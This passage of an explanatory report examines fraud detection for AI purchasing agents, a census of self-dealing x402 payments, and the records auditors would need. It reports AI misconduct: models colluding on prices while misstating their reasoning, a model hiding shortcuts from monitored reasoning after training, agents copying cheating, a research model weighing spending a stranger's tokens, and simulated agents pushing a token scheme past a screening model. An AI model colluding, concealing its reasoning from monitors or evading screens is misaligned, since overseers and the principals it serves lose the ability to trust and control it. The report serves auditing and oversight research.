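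The wording of the opinion was slightly more informative. Auditors had added explanatory language to 56% of the clean opinions at companies the SEC had accused of fraud and 36% of those at similar companies it had not accused. The likelihood ratio is 0.56 / 0.36, or about 1.6, so finding explanatory language would raise a 2% probability of fraud to about 3%.

### How much fraud nobody finds

"The only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught," the economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023). *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the rest using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors checked them for similar fraud more closely than they checked companies with other auditors.

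Suppose that within two years, frauds come to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients but only 2% of other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, then ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three:

detection rate = 2% / 6% = 1/3

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The detection rate ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on how they defined misconduct. Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. This estimate covers frauds that auditors exposed and accounts that companies later had to correct for more than clerical errors, both of which a new auditor is well placed to find.

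Both assumptions are open to question. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies, though they might still have been more dishonest to begin with. The gap in exposed misconduct also largely disappeared in 2004–2006, once the special attention had faded. The second assumption is weaker because the extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which would put the true detection rate below a third. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. But the estimate could also be too low, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on corrections that had little to do with fraud.

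Dyck and colleagues estimated how common fraud is by dividing the frauds that came to light by the detection rate. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by the 33% detection rate gives about 10%. The detection rate for securities fraud alone was 47%, which would give about 7%, but they think 47% is too high because new auditors have no role in finding some of these frauds. *Fraud Power Laws* cites other estimates that 10% to 22% of companies misreport each year.

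Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on employees who overpay suppliers they own. Large listed companies attract more outside attention than a purchasing department, so the detection rate for self-dealing could well be lower than a third. The examiners in ACFE's survey estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, but that figure is based on their opinions rather than measured losses.

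### Why a good test raises mostly false alarms

A further problem with testing every payment to find the hidden frauds is that most payments are honest. Suppose agents make a million payments, of which 1,000 are self-dealing, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

- Correct alerts: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- False alerts: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990
- Share of alerts that are correct: 900 / 10,890 = 8%

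At 15 minutes per alert, one investigator would need about a year and a half to check them all. A more sensitive test would hardly help:

| Change to the example | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| The test catches all self-dealing | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The false-positive rate is 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| A payment must fail two independent tests | 810 | 100 | 89% |
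| Only 100 payments are self-dealing | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

Requiring a payment to fail two tests seems to be the best solution, provided that their errors are unrelated. An honest supplier that charges extra for speed may fail a price test, and if it also receives most of an agent's orders, it would fail a test for concentrated buying too. The last row matters because nobody knows how common self-dealing is among agents. The 1% false-positive rate may also be optimistic. The manipulation detector that Nandi and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 15% of sessions by one type of honest trader.

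This arithmetic helps explain why tips are so valuable. Suppose investigators run the same test only on suppliers that someone has complained about, and one in five of those is guilty. Out of 1,000 suppliers, the test flags 180 of the 200 guilty ones and 8 of the 800 honest ones, so 96% of its alerts are correct. Tracing owners, comparing prices and following money are all much more reliable once somebody has narrowed the search. ACFE's 3% counts only frauds that data analysis was the first to detect, so it leaves out any that the analysis helped to prove after a tip.

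Checking individual payments would also waste money when purchasing agent P buys sales forecasts from C, the operator's hidden affiliate. Each overpayment is 3 cents, so 900 correct alerts would uncover a loss of $27. Testing each supplier's payments as a group makes more sense. If P has 500 suppliers and C is the only dishonest one, a test with the same error rates would flag about five honest suppliers and probably C. An investigator could check all six in a day or two. The operator's obvious response is to spread C's sales over hundreds of wallets, so the investigator would first have to work out which wallets belong together.

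### What carries over to agents

Tips would probably be rarer if AI agents did the buying. Forecasts passed between two programs leave no physical evidence, such as a pile of boxes, to make a clerk suspicious. One operator could also run the buyer, the seller and a set of fake customers, which used to take several people. The scheme could then do as much damage as a fraud with three or more perpetrators, but only one person would know enough to confess.

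Some people could still speak up. An engineer at the operator might know who wrote the rule that ranks C first. The honest suppliers, A and B, have a reason to complain if they keep losing orders to a more expensive rival. But the retailer would have to give them someone to complain to, and they might not notice anything wrong if P never asks them for a quote. Other agents could also report P, but in Vaid's experiments many agents copied a teammate's cheating instead.

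Most of the behavioural signs of human fraud are absent when the suspect is an AI agent. P has no house or car that could show it was living beyond its means. The operator's owner might, but the retailer's staff don't work alongside that person and so are unlikely to notice. Unusual closeness to a supplier does have an equivalent in the payment records, which show how many of P's orders go to C.

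Fear of dismissal doesn't carry over well to AI agents either. In ACFE's cases, 68% of perpetrators lost their jobs, and that risk presumably deters some people. If the retailer switches P off, the operator loses a client but can offer the same agent to someone else under a new name.

Some employers make staff take holidays or rotate jobs, partly so that a stand-in can notice anything odd, and this control could work better on software. ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 8 months where such a rule existed and 12 months elsewhere, with the same doubt about whether the rule caused the difference. Sending an employee away is disruptive, but the retailer could hand P's purchases to another company's agent for a week with little disruption. If the new agent buys equally good forecasts for 10 cents and hardly uses C, the retailer has a good reason to investigate, even though nobody has complained.

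Agents also suit automated checks, because their payments already exist as data and a program can compare every price with little human work. At $300 a day, C's overcharging would cost the retailer about $64,000 if it lasted 7 months, the median for frauds found by automated monitoring. It would cost about $110,000 over 12 months, the typical duration of frauds found through tips, and $164,000 over 18 months, the typical duration of those found by external audits. A daily price check might catch it within a week if A's and B's prices are a fair comparison.

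Many organisations would have to change how they work to do this. In a 2025 survey for ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 39% of respondents said their organisations used data analysis to look for purchasing fraud. 25% used AI or machine learning in their anti-fraud analysis, up from 18% in 2024, and 29% automated any routine investigation tasks. Fewer than 1% of the members invited gave usable answers, and those interested in the technology may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower.

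Even full payment records would not show that the operator owns C. In cases of human fraud, somebody who knew about such a connection often started the investigation. Investigators of agents would more often have to rely on automated tests to find the first evidence among millions of mostly honest payments.

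## What did network analysis find in AI agents' payments?

About 85% of the x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group. That is the main result of *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a census that Ling, Zhou and two colleagues published in July 2026. It covers 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days, from September 2025 to June 2026. The researchers had no list of proven fake payments to learn from, and they couldn't rely on most of the signs used to detect human wash traders, because honest agents show them too.

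### Why the older signs fail

On an exchange, a wash trader usually behaves differently from an ordinary customer. An honest purchasing agent behaves much like a wash trader:

| Sign of wash trading | Why an honest agent may show it |
|---|---|
| Heavy, regular, automated trading | The buyer is a program and may make a purchase every few seconds |
| Identical or round amounts | Many sellers charge a fixed price, such as $0.001 per request |
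| Many wallets with one source of funds | A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents may top them all up from one account |
| Wallets that become active together | A business may switch on all its agents on the same day |
| Dealing with only one counterparty | An agent with a single job may need only one supplier |

The trade-size tests that Cong and colleagues used on exchanges would be misleading here, because a seller with one fixed price receives the same amount every time. Tests that depend on bids and offers don't work either, because an x402 payment is just a transfer of tokens.

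### Where the money ends up

Ling and colleagues therefore based their main test on value closure, or whether money ever leaves a cluster. Suppose a company puts $50 into each of 200 wallets, and its agents spend the $10,000 on weather data. An independent seller would keep the money or spend it on its own costs. If the company secretly owns the seller, the $10,000 can go back to the account it came from and pay for another round. After 40 rounds the ledger would show $400,000 of sales, all made with the same $10,000.

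This test still works on agents because it doesn't depend on how the buyer behaves. Funding many wallets from one account is normal, but a facilitator only passes money on to the seller. Returning the seller's revenue to the account that funded the buyers requires a separate transfer, which honest trade seldom involves. Refunds are an exception, but they shouldn't amount to nearly everything a seller earns.

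An operator could avoid that transfer by leaving the money with the seller. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells blockchain data, describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days. The payments were about 0.7 cents each and totaled roughly $92,000. The receiving address made only six payments of its own. A test for returned money can't show whether that address belongs to an honest seller that hasn't spent its income or to an affiliate of the buyer.

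### From raw transfers to three classes

The census sorted the payments in five steps:

1. **Find the payments.** The contract that runs USDC records a marker whenever it carries out a transfer by signed authorisation. Ling and colleagues kept the marked transfers that a known facilitator had relayed. Two separately maintained lists gave them 30 facilitators, 29 of which were on both.
2. **Find the payer.** They counted whoever signed the authorisation as the payer, not the facilitator.
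3. **Link the wallets.** They put wallets in one cluster if the same source had funded them, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. A source counted only if nearly all the wallets it funded paid the same collecting address, or *hub*. This ruled out exchanges, which fund thousands of unrelated wallets.
4. **Draw the graph.** Its arrows show x402 payments, the transfers that funded the payers and the transfers out of each hub.
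5. **Sort the payments.** A payment is *fictitious* if the payer and recipient are the same wallet, or if it took place in a cluster from which no money at all escaped. It is *internal* if both wallets are in one cluster that wasn't completely closed. All other payments are *unattributed*.

Limiting the census to listed facilitators has little effect on the number of payments but greatly reduces their total value. Without that limit, the census would have included 140.3 million payments worth $772 million, because other businesses move large sums by the same kind of transfer. Bitquery counted all such transfers on five blockchains in August 2026 and got $2.59 billion, 88% of it from one contract that moves tokens between blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses the same broad definition and treats the resulting count as an upper limit. The narrower definition leaves out sellers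 that submit payments to the blockchain themselves.

The graph needs to include the funding and return transfers because the x402 payments alone look like a set of stars, in which many wallets pay one hub and almost nothing flows back. The hub sends money back to the funder through an ordinary transfer, so a search for loops among only the x402 payments could easily miss the circulation.

Tracing a wallet's funder can also give the wrong answer. Bitquery found that almost all the apparent funders of 20 wallets, which relayed nine out of ten payments on Base, were fake. Scammers had sent the wallets counterfeit tokens from addresses that closely resembled real ones. The real funder had paid all 20 wallets in the same instalments. The wallets seem to belong to one facilitator that divides its work among them, which would explain the common control without any misconduct.

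### What the census found

| Class | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, almost all of the self-payments in the census. They started in November 2025 and all stopped two weeks later, within two seconds of one another. The rest of the fictitious class consists mainly of four closed clusters, whose hubs handled $779,489, none of which left the clusters. Self-payments therefore seem to account for nearly all of the fictitious value.

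Internal payments were the largest class by count but the smallest by value, because they averaged less than 9 cents. Fictitious payments averaged 82 cents.

When Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator, they also found that three operators accounted for half of all payments. Without this grouping, the market might look fairly broad, because half of the payments came from 112 wallets.

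### The cost of a strict rule

The largest cluster is centred on a hub that the payment service lnpay advertises under its own domain. A single funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments to the hub, 23% of all the payments in the census, worth $415,765 in total. The hub sent $408,848 back to the funder:

408,848 / 415,765 = 98.34%

The other $6,917 left the cluster, so the payments count as internal rather than fictitious. If the rule had allowed 2% of the money to leave, the fictitious class would have made up at least 44% of payments instead of 21%. Its share of the total value would have changed little, since this cluster handled less than 1% of the money in the census.

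An operator can evade the strict rule by sending one cent to an outsider. But the strict rule makes the fictitious share hard to dispute, whereas a looser rule would be more likely to wrongly flag an honest business. For example, lnpay could be moving tokens between wallets it manages to record its customers' use of a real service. Ling and colleagues cite its product page as an example of how wallet providers fund many agents from one account. They compare internal payments to entries in a payment processor's own books, which may reflect real business but aren't separate sales. They make no claim about any operator's intent or its business outside the ledger.

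Ling and colleagues also calculated an *inflation factor* for each cluster by dividing its total number of payments by the number that reached an outsider. The factor is close to 1 for a cluster that mostly pays outsiders. In one cluster, four wallets made 8.9 million payments to the hub while 1,139 payments went outside, giving a factor of about 7,800.

### How much of the trade was independent?

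The census puts independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is the value of all payments that can't be proven fictitious. It drops to $12.8 million without the assumption that every internal payment reflects a real sale. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. The ledger has no information that would narrow this 108-fold range.

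The lower figure is probably too low, because many honest services may never have joined the catalogue. The catalogue is also a poor guide to who is selling. Its 25,163 listings for Base point to 811 receiving addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Two of the addresses account for 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them.

But the lower figure isn't a guaranteed minimum either, because it could include sales by hidden affiliates. A search for a common funder wouldn't link purchasing agent P to its operator's hidden supplier C, because their wallets have different funders. Value closure wouldn't link them either, because the retailer's money never comes back. P's purchases from C would therefore be unattributed, and would count towards the $187,861 if C were in the catalogue.

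### Could the clusters be wrong?

The rule for linking wallets could also wrongly group an honest seller with its customer. Suppose the retailer funded 300 purchasing agents that bought only from A. The agents would share a funder and a hub, so A would join the retailer's cluster and its sales would count as internal, even though the two companies are unconnected.

To guard against such errors, Ling and colleagues looked for a second sign of common control in each of the three largest clusters. The lnpay hub returned nearly all the money it received, which an independent seller would not do. In another cluster, the hub made a repayment 16 seconds after a payer received funding.

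The evidence is weaker for the second-largest cluster, which includes a service called t54 and made 22% of all payments. Seventy percent of its payers made their first payment on the same day, and t54 advertises the cluster's hub under its own domain. However, one large customer switching on its agents could produce the same pattern.

If every cluster without a second sign turned out to be independent traders, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%. Reclassifying t54's cluster as well would reduce it to about 51%. Ling and colleagues give a range of 72% to 85%. In their summary, they describe the whole 85% as operators paying their own addresses, but that goes further than their definition of an internal payment, since a shared funder doesn't prove that one party controls the wallets.

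### What timing adds

The timing of payments provides some evidence that doesn't depend on funding. For payers with at least 50 payments, Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over 24 hours, on a scale where 0 means the same rate day and night. The median was 0.79 for customers of services in the catalogue, 0.12 for payers in the internal clusters and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious class.

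The AUC for catalogue customers against fictitious payers was 0.85, so the customer had the stronger daily rhythm in 85% of random pairs. The AUC for catalogue customers against payers in the internal clusters was 0.78.

The rhythm probably comes from people being awake when they use their agents. An honest agent that runs on a fixed schedule would not have it, and a wash trader could easily add it. The test should become less useful as agents do more work unprompted.

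How long a wallet stayed active also helped identify fictitious and internal payments. In the census, 73% of all payers were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of those in the fictitious and internal clusters, where operators who had set up a fleet of wallets kept using it. Activity on a single day was therefore a poor sign that a wallet belonged to one of these clusters, even though such a wallet may look like a throwaway bot.

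### Guessing at the rest

Ling and colleagues also tried to estimate how many payers in the unattributed class were fake. Seven people looked at summaries of 500 payers' behaviour and labelled each one independent, manufactured or unclear. The researchers then trained three kinds of statistical model on the 438 payers with a clear majority label. By majority vote, the models flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers in the unattributed class as behaving like manufactured ones.

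This estimate deserves little weight. The labellers could judge payers only by their behaviour, so if they assumed that machine-like payers were fake, the models learned that assumption. Agreement among the models doesn't make the estimate more reliable, because they all learned from the same labels.

The result may also be unreliable because the models seem to work differently on unattributed payers than on labelled ones. In tests on the labelled payers, each model caught about 84% of those that people had called manufactured. Even if every unattributed payer were manufactured, the models should therefore have flagged only about 84% of them, but they flagged 88%. Ling and colleagues call the result a soft estimate and leave it out of their main figures.

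### Was an AI paying?

A ledger can't show whether an AI made a payment, because an ordinary script can leave an identical record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the share of payments made by AIs. Hodge started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million.

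Hodge then counted a payer as a possible AI agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Payers that passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that keep buying one service at one price.

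The screens would also let some fake trade through. A hub like lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets, meets the ten-buyer requirement no matter who controls those wallets. Counting buyers is useful only after an investigator has worked out which wallets the same party controls.

### Other counts

The current version of the survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 432,913 payments, worth $130,171 in total, made through a single contract on Base up to September 2026. That is about 0.3% of the census by count and by value, so it can't confirm the shares that Ling and colleagues found.

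About 80% of the money moved on 4 December 2025. Recipients split a payment of $9,997 in half each time they passed the money on, into amounts of about $4,999, then $2,499, then $1,250. If they forward both halves each time, every step adds almost $10,000 to the recorded volume without any new money. Addresses that forwarded at least 95% of what they received accounted for at least 42% of that day's volume.

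Shen and colleagues call these transfers self-cycling. Forwarding shows that the total counts the same dollars several times, but not that one person controlled the wallets. To learn whether one person did, an investigator would have to trace who funded the wallets and where the money ended up. The busiest month, March 2026, had no such cascade, and its 240,098 payments totaled only $326.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, produced with the data company Artemis, reports $15.0 million over 109.6 million x402 payments up to April 2026, after removing identified wash trades and tests. The value is close to the $12.8 million that the census leaves unattributed, but the count is more than five times the census's 20.5 million. Visa's figures include other blockchains and cover different dates, which explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from large numbers of very small payments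 that Visa's filter keeps and the census's filter removes.

Published totals can be even further off. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, blockchain data showed about $3 million, and Artemis's wash-trading filter reduced that to $1.6 million. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in the industry and so has no obvious reason to understate payment volume.

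### Why anyone would fake a payment

Operators have a reason to inflate their payment counts, because public indexes such as x402scan use them to rank services. Promoters of some crypto tokens also cite the volume of x402 payments.

Inflating the payment count costs an operator almost nothing, since the facilitator usually pays the blockchain's fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000 (plausible range $96,000 to $554,000), or about a quarter of a cent per payment. The operators they could name accounted for about two thirds of the payments, and so for about two thirds of the fees that facilitators covered. lnpay's cluster made 31.6 million payments, but only $6,917 left the cluster.

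The number of payments rose while the number of payers fell. In October 2025, about 175,000 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By December, 47,000 wallets were making an average of 920 each. New customers would have increased the number of wallets, whereas an existing operator can raise the average number of payments by leaving a program running.

Wash traders responded to a similar incentive in the market for NFTs, which are digital collectibles. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) identifies 12,413 cases of wash trading on the Ethereum blockchain, worth more than $3.4 billion. LooksRare, a marketplace that rewarded users with tokens based on how much they traded, accounted for 97% of that value. In about 60% of the cases, two accounts traded an item back and forth. Many of the schemes lost money, partly because of fees, which x402 operators don't have to pay if their facilitator covers them.

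On 1 January 2026, Coinbase started charging for each payment through its facilitator, which had handled 64% of the payments in the census. Daily payments fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the period. Several fleets of wallets shut down around the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. Coinbase now gives users 1,000 free payments a month and charges a tenth of a cent for each additional one. At that price, lnpay's 31.6 million payments would have cost about $31,500, more than four times the amount that left the cluster.

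## What records would an auditor of AI agents need?

Ling and colleagues could not determine how much x402 trade was independent, because the ledger holds too little information. To decide whether purchasing agent P is overpaying its operator's hidden affiliate C, an auditor would need four facts that the ledger lacks: who controls each agent, what the principal told the buyer to do, whether the seller delivered, and why the agent chose that seller. Some kind of record exists for each fact, but the operator would write most of these records.

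### Who controls the agent

An auditor looking for an agent's owner would naturally start with a register. EIP-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, gives each agent a public identifier and attaches a description of its services and feedback on its work. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 feedback records on 3 August 2026.

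Most of the identities are on one network and most of the feedback is on another. BNB Smart Chain has 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, or about one record for every 20 agents. Base has 10% of the identities and 79% of the feedback, or about ten records per agent. Base's higher ratio doesn't show that its feedback is more reliable, because the study used network totals, which don't identify who wrote the feedback. An operator could register 50 agents and have them all praise C.

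Nothing stops one party from using many names. Sun, Xiong and colleagues point out that registries tie a name to a key without limiting the influence someone can gain by creating more names. Some systems reduce the benefit of extra names. In Kleros, a service for settling disputes, a juror's chance of being selected is proportional to the money they have deposited, so splitting one deposit among 50 names gains nothing. But this doesn't reveal who is behind the names.

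A register can expose operators who carelessly use one wallet for several agents. Jin and colleagues sampled 746 registered agents that offer tools to other agents and looked up each one's wallet, or its owner's address if the register listed no separate wallet. They found 605 different addresses, so well over a hundred agents shared an address with another agent. Some of the shared addresses may belong to platforms that register agents for their customers.

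To make it harder for P's operator to register C under another name, a register would have to verify each agent's legal owner and list everyone who can change its instructions, private memory or spending limits. EIP-8004 requires neither. An operator could still hide its control of an agent, but it would have to lie instead of just keeping quiet.

### What the principal told it to do

Signed payment mandates are the most developed of the four kinds of record. Under AP2, Google's specification, each purchase has a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a payment mandate for how it pays. The seller signs the contents of the basket, and both mandates include a *hash* of that signed document. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code, so nobody can later swap one basket for another unnoticed.

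AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent outsiders from planting instructions, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The user has to approve the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and ordinary code has to check them.

Mastercard and Google developed a compatible system called Verifiable Intent. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) as a single tamper-resistant record of the cardholder's identity, instructions and resulting purchase. The article announces the system but does not test it.

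Suppose the retailer signs a mandate that lets P buy forecasts from A, B and C for up to 15 cents each and $1,500 a day. P buys 10,000 forecasts from C at 13 cents each, for a total of $1,300, and every purchase is within the mandate. A mandate can stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but it doesn't stop P's operator from abusing the authority that the retailer gave.

The retailer could add a rule that P must take the lowest of three signed quotes, since AP2 lets developers define new limits. But if the rule is in the checkout mandate, the merchant, C, would check it. The rule would be safer in the payment mandate, because the company that supplies the payment credential checks the limits there. Even that check may not be independent, since AP2 allows one company to play every role in a purchase. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how an investigator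 can obtain them.

A US Senate bill would make some records compulsory. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, 2026). It appears to be still there. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require consumers' agents, and in effect their providers, to avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records in real time. Users could not waive these duties.

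The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) barred conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". P gains nothing when it buys from C, so its operator could argue that this clause doesn't apply. The draft also barred foreseeable harm to the user and anything contrary to the user's reasonable expectations, which would probably cover the overcharge. However, it applied only to agents acting on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so purchases from three small forecast sellers would probably fall outside it.

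The draft would also have required the agent to keep the records and show them to the user on request, except for any that the user had told it to delete. An operator could delete incriminating records and claim that the user had asked for the deletion. Existing banking guidance doesn't solve this problem. Ren and colleagues note in their survey of trading agents that the American guidance on checking financial models, revised in April 2026, leaves out AI agents.

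### Whether the seller delivered

An x402 seller can sign an offer that fixes its terms, then sign a receipt after the sale. An auditor could use both to catch a seller that charged more than it quoted. But a signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, not that the statement is true.

A receipt is normally good evidence because the buyer and seller have opposing interests, so a buyer won't confirm the arrival of goods that never came. That safeguard is gone if one operator controls both P and C. C can sign 10,000 receipts for forecasts it never produced, and P can countersign them, all with valid signatures. AP2's checkout receipt is even less useful here because it records whether the seller accepted the mandate, not whether anything arrived.

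Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for *receipt soundness*, meaning a limit on how easily work that fails the agreed requirements can still be accepted. Seven provided it only in part or under extra assumptions, and the other five, including AP2 and x402, did not provide it. This is not really a defect in a payment standard, which is only meant to authorise payments, but an auditor has to find proof of delivery elsewhere.

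Sun and colleagues argue that a receipt should contain evidence about the work itself, and that the payment system should check this evidence before releasing money. A hash of the delivered file would be a start. If C sent the same forecast 10,000 times, all the receipts would contain the same hash, though C could avoid this by changing one digit each time.

The retailer's own systems hold better evidence, in records that neither P nor C writes. The retailer can check whether its stock-ordering software ever used C's forecasts, and compare those forecasts with what customers bought. These checks would be harder for a service that leaves few records, such as advice.

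A mismatch between payment and delivery can also be accidental. Among problems developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, Jin and colleagues found one program that kept completed work after the payment failed and another that did paid work without collecting the money.

### Why the agent chose this seller

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor could search this text for P's reason for choosing C. Ren and colleagues class written reasoning as a *management representation*, the auditing term for what a company's managers say about their own conduct. They rank this lowest of their five grades of evidence and rank confirmation from an outside source, such as a broker, highest. Yet of the ten kinds of record they looked for in studies of trading agents, written reasoning was the most common, and outside records and reruns on identical inputs were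 the two rarest.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether written reasoning would reveal collusion. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in a simulated market with two sellers, and eight of them did so again with three. Lee and Park scored collusion by profit:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means ordinary competition, 1 means the sellers earned as much as a monopolist, and a negative score means they undercut each other into lower profits. The researchers then compared the influences that each model mentioned, such as its rival's last price, with those that statistically predicted its behaviour. These are some of the results with two sellers:

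| Model | Collusion | Accuracy of stated influences (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, but still earned more than half of the extra profit available to a monopolist. An auditor who took accurate reasoning as a sign of good conduct would have passed it. Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, gave one of the least accurate accounts, but its reasoning openly included an intention to cooperate on price, so anyone who read it could have caught the collusion. The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion" therefore goes too far. The paper more carefully concludes that reasoning is not enough by itself and that auditors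 should start from prices.

Nine models are also too few to establish whether accuracy and collusion are related. And the score counts any high profit as collusion, including the kind of habitual overpricing that Tran and Yu found.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 13 October 2026) describes such a case to explain why Google doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model had improved greatly. Auditors should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised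 what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Reasoning logs are still useful to an auditor because they can contain incriminating evidence. OpenAI's logs, for example, contained its research model's deliberations about spending a stranger's tokens. But if P only has a rule that ranks C first, its reasoning could be honest and still reveal nothing about who owns C. An auditor would learn more from the offers P received, its ranking rule and a dated history of who edited that rule.

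### Linking the records

Even with all these records, an auditor who examines one payment at a time can miss a scheme. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated an exchange with ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent, a wealthy trader, had instructions to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit. In four of the eight runs, another language model screened every financial request and could allow it, flag it but let it through, or block it. The screening model saw a few of the requesting agent's recent messages but not the other agents' messages.

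Li and colleagues reconstructed a scheme in which agents coordinated in private and promoted a token called MOON in public. A follower took a position in it. The screen repeatedly blocked attempts to sell out, but a later request got through, and the creator's token balance changed in the same round. The researchers could see the whole scheme only after they had put the messages, the screen's decisions and the account balances on one timeline. Blocking individual sales hadn't ended the scheme, because the agents could keep sending messages and try again.

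Li and colleagues couldn't prove in their reconstruction that the successful request changed the balance, because the logs had no identifier linking requests to ledger changes. All ten agents also had adversarial roles, so the study can't show how often honest trading would look like a scheme once someone linked the records.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same gap in an ordinary purchase. A user asks an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links these records. Luitel notes that S. 5051 would not expressly require such a link. The US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity, but has proposed to start with agents inside organisations and leave those from untrusted outside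 sources for later.

Luitel's solution is a *task reference*, a random code for one job that every company involved stores with its own records. For P, it would connect the retailer's instructions, the quotes, the payment and the delivery. An auditor could then see that P stopped asking A and B for quotes the day after someone at the operator edited its ranking rule. But what C does with the money is a separate job, so the reference would end at C and the auditor would still have to trace the money from there.

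### What the records would cost

Records detailed enough to expose C would also reveal a lot about the retailer, including which products it plans to stock. AP2 and Verifiable Intent use *selective disclosure*, which shows each party only the details it needs. A seller that has to check P's price limit still learns the most that P may pay, so an honest supplier that used to charge 10 cents might ask for 15 next time. The auditor needs the parts that sellers don't see, so someone has to keep the complete records.

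A shared code can also let companies track a user across services, so Luitel would make each task reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task. Logs also create a security risk. In one of the faults Jin and colleagues collected, a program wrote its own access credentials into its log.

The operator may consider P's ranking rule a trade secret, sometimes with good reason. It could deposit a hash of the rule with an outsider every day and show the text only to the auditor, so that it couldn't substitute an innocent version after a complaint. A hash can reveal the contents of a short document. For example, an outsider can hash every plausible price until one matches. AP2 guards against this by requiring the document to include a signature with a random element before anyone hashes it.

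Storing the records should be cheap. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049. If each payment produced a megabyte of records, storing them would cost roughly $230 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Checking them would cost far more. The average payment was 5.5 cents, so a one-cent check on each would cost 18% of the total paid, even if the AI reading the records never made a mistake.

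### Who writes the records

Signatures, hashes and tamper-evident logs can show that someone changed a record later, but they don't prevent the operator from writing a false one in the first place. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't control for every stage of its work. In their invented example, an agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. The equivalents for P and C might be:

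| Missing fact | Record the operator can write | Record someone else holds |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls C | C's entry in an agent register | Server bills, and identity checks at the bank or exchange where C withdraws its money |
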